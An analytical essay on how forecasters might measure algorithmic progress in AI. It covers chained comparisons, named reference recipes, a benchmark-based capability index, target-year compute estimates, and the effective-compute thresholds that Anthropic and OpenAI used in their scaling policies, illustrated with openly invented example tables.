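When a base year is out of date, statisticians can link shorter series together, as the United Nations chapter recommends. If they link every period, they compare each period only with the one before, using recent prices, and multiply the changes together. A forecaster could do the same with AI by comparing the methods of 2022 with those of 2020, the methods of 2024 with those of 2022, and so on.

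Each comparison would then be between methods that developers were using at nearly the same time and knew how to tune. Researchers could measure the latest improvement without guessing how a 2020 model would perform at 1e30 FLOP.

If every comparison uses the same level of performance, the multiplication is exact. Writing C for the compute that each year's methods need to reach that level,

(C₂₀₂₀ / C₂₀₂₂) × (C₂₀₂₂ / C₂₀₂₄) × (C₂₀₂₄ / C₂₀₂₆) = C₂₀₂₀ / C₂₀₂₆

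because the terms in the middle cancel. But to apply this at the level of the best 2026 models, a forecaster has to know how much compute 2020 methods would need to reach it, so the long extrapolation is back. In practice, researchers would measure each link at a level that was typical of its time. The table shows why this matters when gains vary with scale. The numbers are invented.

| Level of performance | Gain, 2020 to 2022 | Gain, 2022 to 2024 | Gain, 2024 to 2026 | Total gain |
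|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Best models of 2024 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Best models of 2026 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 500 |

Measuring each link at the best level of its own time gives gains of 2, 5 and 5. Their product is 50, which is not the total gain at any of the three levels. Suppose a model trained with 1e27 physical FLOP reaches the 2026 level. Developers using 2020 methods would have needed 5e29 FLOP to match it, but the chain gives 5e28. Measuring every link on small models might give a total gain of 12, which implies 1.2e28 FLOP.

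The switch from LSTMs to Transformers shows how large this error could be. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute and about 8,000 times at 1e23 FLOP. A chain that used the 2017 value for the switch would still use 77 times no matter how large later Transformers became.

In another respect, chaining is an improvement. A comparison with the LSTM counts growth in compute as progress in algorithms. Chaining avoids this because a developer who scales up an unchanged method adds a link of exactly 1.

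A yearly chain also avoids the overestimate that comes from multiplying the gains of separately tested components. It compares whole recipes, so the measurement includes the interactions among each recipe's components.

The total is finite even if a direct comparison is impossible. Suppose 2020 methods could never reach the level of the best 2026 models. The first entry in the table's bottom row would then be infinite, but the chain doesn't use that entry, so its total is still 50. However, this total is an index of accumulated improvements and no longer describes what anyone would have needed in 2020. To forecast a date with it, we would have to express the training requirement in the same chained unit. That means extending the chain to a method that can reach transformative AI, and nobody can measure that last link until the method exists.

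### Naming a reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues argue that an efficiency trend is meaningful only if it has a fixed reference algorithm. A forecaster who applied this would name a training recipe instead of a year, in enough detail that someone else could follow it. For the retro Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues list settings including the activation function, the method of representing word order, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer, the text collection and the number of tokens per parameter. A recipe this detailed leaves no doubt about which laboratory's methods count or whether the experts may improve on them.

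The forecaster then reports the gain as a CEG function of training scale. For the change from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to Chinchilla's split, Gundlach and colleagues derive a function that approaches a power law at large scales. A forecaster could summarise it briefly as a gain of about 130 for a run of 1e26 FLOP, roughly tripling with each further tenfold increase in compute. A reader can use those two numbers to calculate the gain for another run, provided that the power law holds at that scale.

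A forecaster who publishes a function also needs to state the range over which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% and got a total gain of 485 to 35,860 when they held the LSTM's measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range overstates the uncertainty, because that calculation also changes the predicted losses of models they had already trained. Two forecasters could still publish the same exponent with the same margin of error and disagree widely about the total gain it implies.

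The main drawback is that a single number can no longer describe the efficiency of methods. Davidson multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending, and the software term would have to depend on the size of the run. An economic model can include such a term, but the forecaster has to specify it for run sizes far beyond the range of any experiment.

Even with a precise reference recipe, the compute requirement may not be finite. If the recipe's performance levels off below the target, no amount of compute will reach it. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the reference, so a forecaster might need to report it against both an old recipe and a current one. Gundlach and colleagues plot the same series of models against three reference recipes.

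### A capability index

Another option is to state the target as a level of capability and leave compute out of the definition. Ho and colleagues built a scale that could serve this purpose from 1,324 benchmark scores of 179 models. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common.

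The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to set them. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The fit uses no information about compute, so the scale has no base year and doesn't depend on an imaginary training run. Compute enters only when Ho and colleagues use the scale to measure progress in methods. They assume that

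capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share a recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

Ho and colleagues then kept k at that value and calculated b for each model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

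e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The result is sensitive to k. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives about fourfold, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives about twentyfold. Across the three families, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

This calculation attributes all progress to b. Raising b shifts the whole line upwards, so a new method gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues consider what would happen if new methods raised k instead. If k rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and the old and new methods performed equally well at 1e21 FLOP, the old method would need about 3 times as much compute to match a new model trained with 1e23 FLOP, 10 times as much at 1e25, and 100 times as much at 1e29. The capability gain at fixed compute would also grow, from 0.18 units at 1e23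 FLOP to 0.74 at 1e29.

Testing this would take frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough of them. Their sixfold estimate therefore depends on the same assumption as a constant conversion factor. They add that the relationship between capability and the logarithm of compute might not be linear.

The straight line also doesn't allow for the possibility that performance with the old methods levels off. Taken literally, the average k implies that a developer could have closed the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by using GPT-4's methods with about 520 times as much compute. Because a straight line never levels off, the formula gives a finite answer for any gap. Converting the index back into FLOP this way therefore can't show whether the old methods would have reached the target.

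A forecaster can avoid the conversion by extrapolating the index over time. This removes the assumption about old methods but requires assuming that developers will keep finding improvements at a similar rate. Ho and colleagues found that the index's growth rate roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. An extrapolation made that September would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

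A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows where transformative AI lies on the scale. Benchmarks cover only a small part of economically useful work, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what a score of 3 means. They found that scores are closely related to the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Task length is easier to understand, but a forecaster would still have to decide how long the tasks must be before AI transforms the economy.

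One number also can't show that a model is strong in some areas and weak in others. Claude models did better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If one missing skill is enough to prevent full automation, an index that averages over many skills could keep rising while models still lack that skill.

### The target year's physical FLOP

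A forecaster could instead estimate how many physical FLOP developers will need with the methods they have at the time. The requirement then becomes a series of numbers, one for each year.

| Year | Physical FLOP needed with that year's methods | Largest affordable run |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | No amount is enough | 1e27 |
| 2030 | 1e30 | 1e28 |
| 2032 | 1e29 | 1e29 |

In this forecast, researchers find a method by 2030 that can reach the target, and developers can afford to use it in 2032. The limits of 2020 methods don't matter. An infinite requirement in 2028 isn't a problem either, because it only means that the target is out of reach that year.

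These numbers are also easier to check. If developers in 2032 use 1e29 FLOP and fall far short of the target, the estimate for that year was too low. With a base-year unit, a forecaster could attribute the same failure to either a higher requirement or less improvement in methods than expected, and it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

The middle column is hard to fill in. Dividing a 2020 requirement by a projected gain in efficiency is the obvious method, but the result depends on the 2020 counterfactual as much as before, and the new label makes this harder to notice. A forecaster could instead start from the abilities of current models and judge how far better methods and more compute would take them. This approach relies on better evidence, but the forecaster still has to predict inventions.

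Physical FLOP also combine two things that forecasters often want to separate. To estimate what would happen if algorithmic research slowed by half, a forecaster can change one growth rate in Davidson's framework, but with target-year FLOP they would have to estimate the whole middle column again. The two columns also affect each other, because researchers develop methods to suit the compute they have.

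### Comparing neighbouring models

Effective compute is much less troublesome when the two models are close together. AI companies have used it for such comparisons to decide when to test a new model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. A plain count of FLOP would have missed part of what the policy covered, since Anthropic used "scaling" to include improvements from better algorithms as well as from more compute.

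OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its 2023 framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's commitment to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold interval but extended the period to six months. It defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K, where the baseline is the last model that was comprehensively assessed. Suppose the baseline was trained with 1e25 FLOP, and a new model performs as well as the baseline would have if trained the same way with 5e25. The increase is fivefold, so the new model also needs a comprehensive assessment.

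This comparison requires little extrapolation. The company has trained the baseline model and has its data, so it only needs to know how the recipe would perform with four times as much compute. In the earlier example where the methods had exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, the gain changes by only about a third over a fourfold range of compute. The baseline also moves forward after each comprehensive assessment, so errors don't build up as they do in a long chain of comparisons.

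The rule also works if no amount of compute would bring the old recipe up to the new model's performance. The increase then has no finite value, but it is certainly more than fourfold, so the company knows it has to run the tests. The policy also bars Anthropic from training a model with "1x or more" of the effective compute of one that requires stronger security, until that security is in place. This is even simpler to check and takes no scaling law, because the company only has to determine whether the new model is at least as capable as the earlier one.

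The short-range version still had problems. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Anthropic also had no way to express the value of later fine-tuning and better prompting in the same unit, so the policy counted those improvements in months.

A fourfold interval is also safe only if dangerous abilities don't appear suddenly within it. The first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer as well. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

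Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Neither requirement mentions effective compute.

The idea remains in a footnote about the speed of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, Anthropic counts this as a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of about 81 times. This compares growth over a year or two, so it doesn't require an estimate of what the methods of a distant base year could have achieved.
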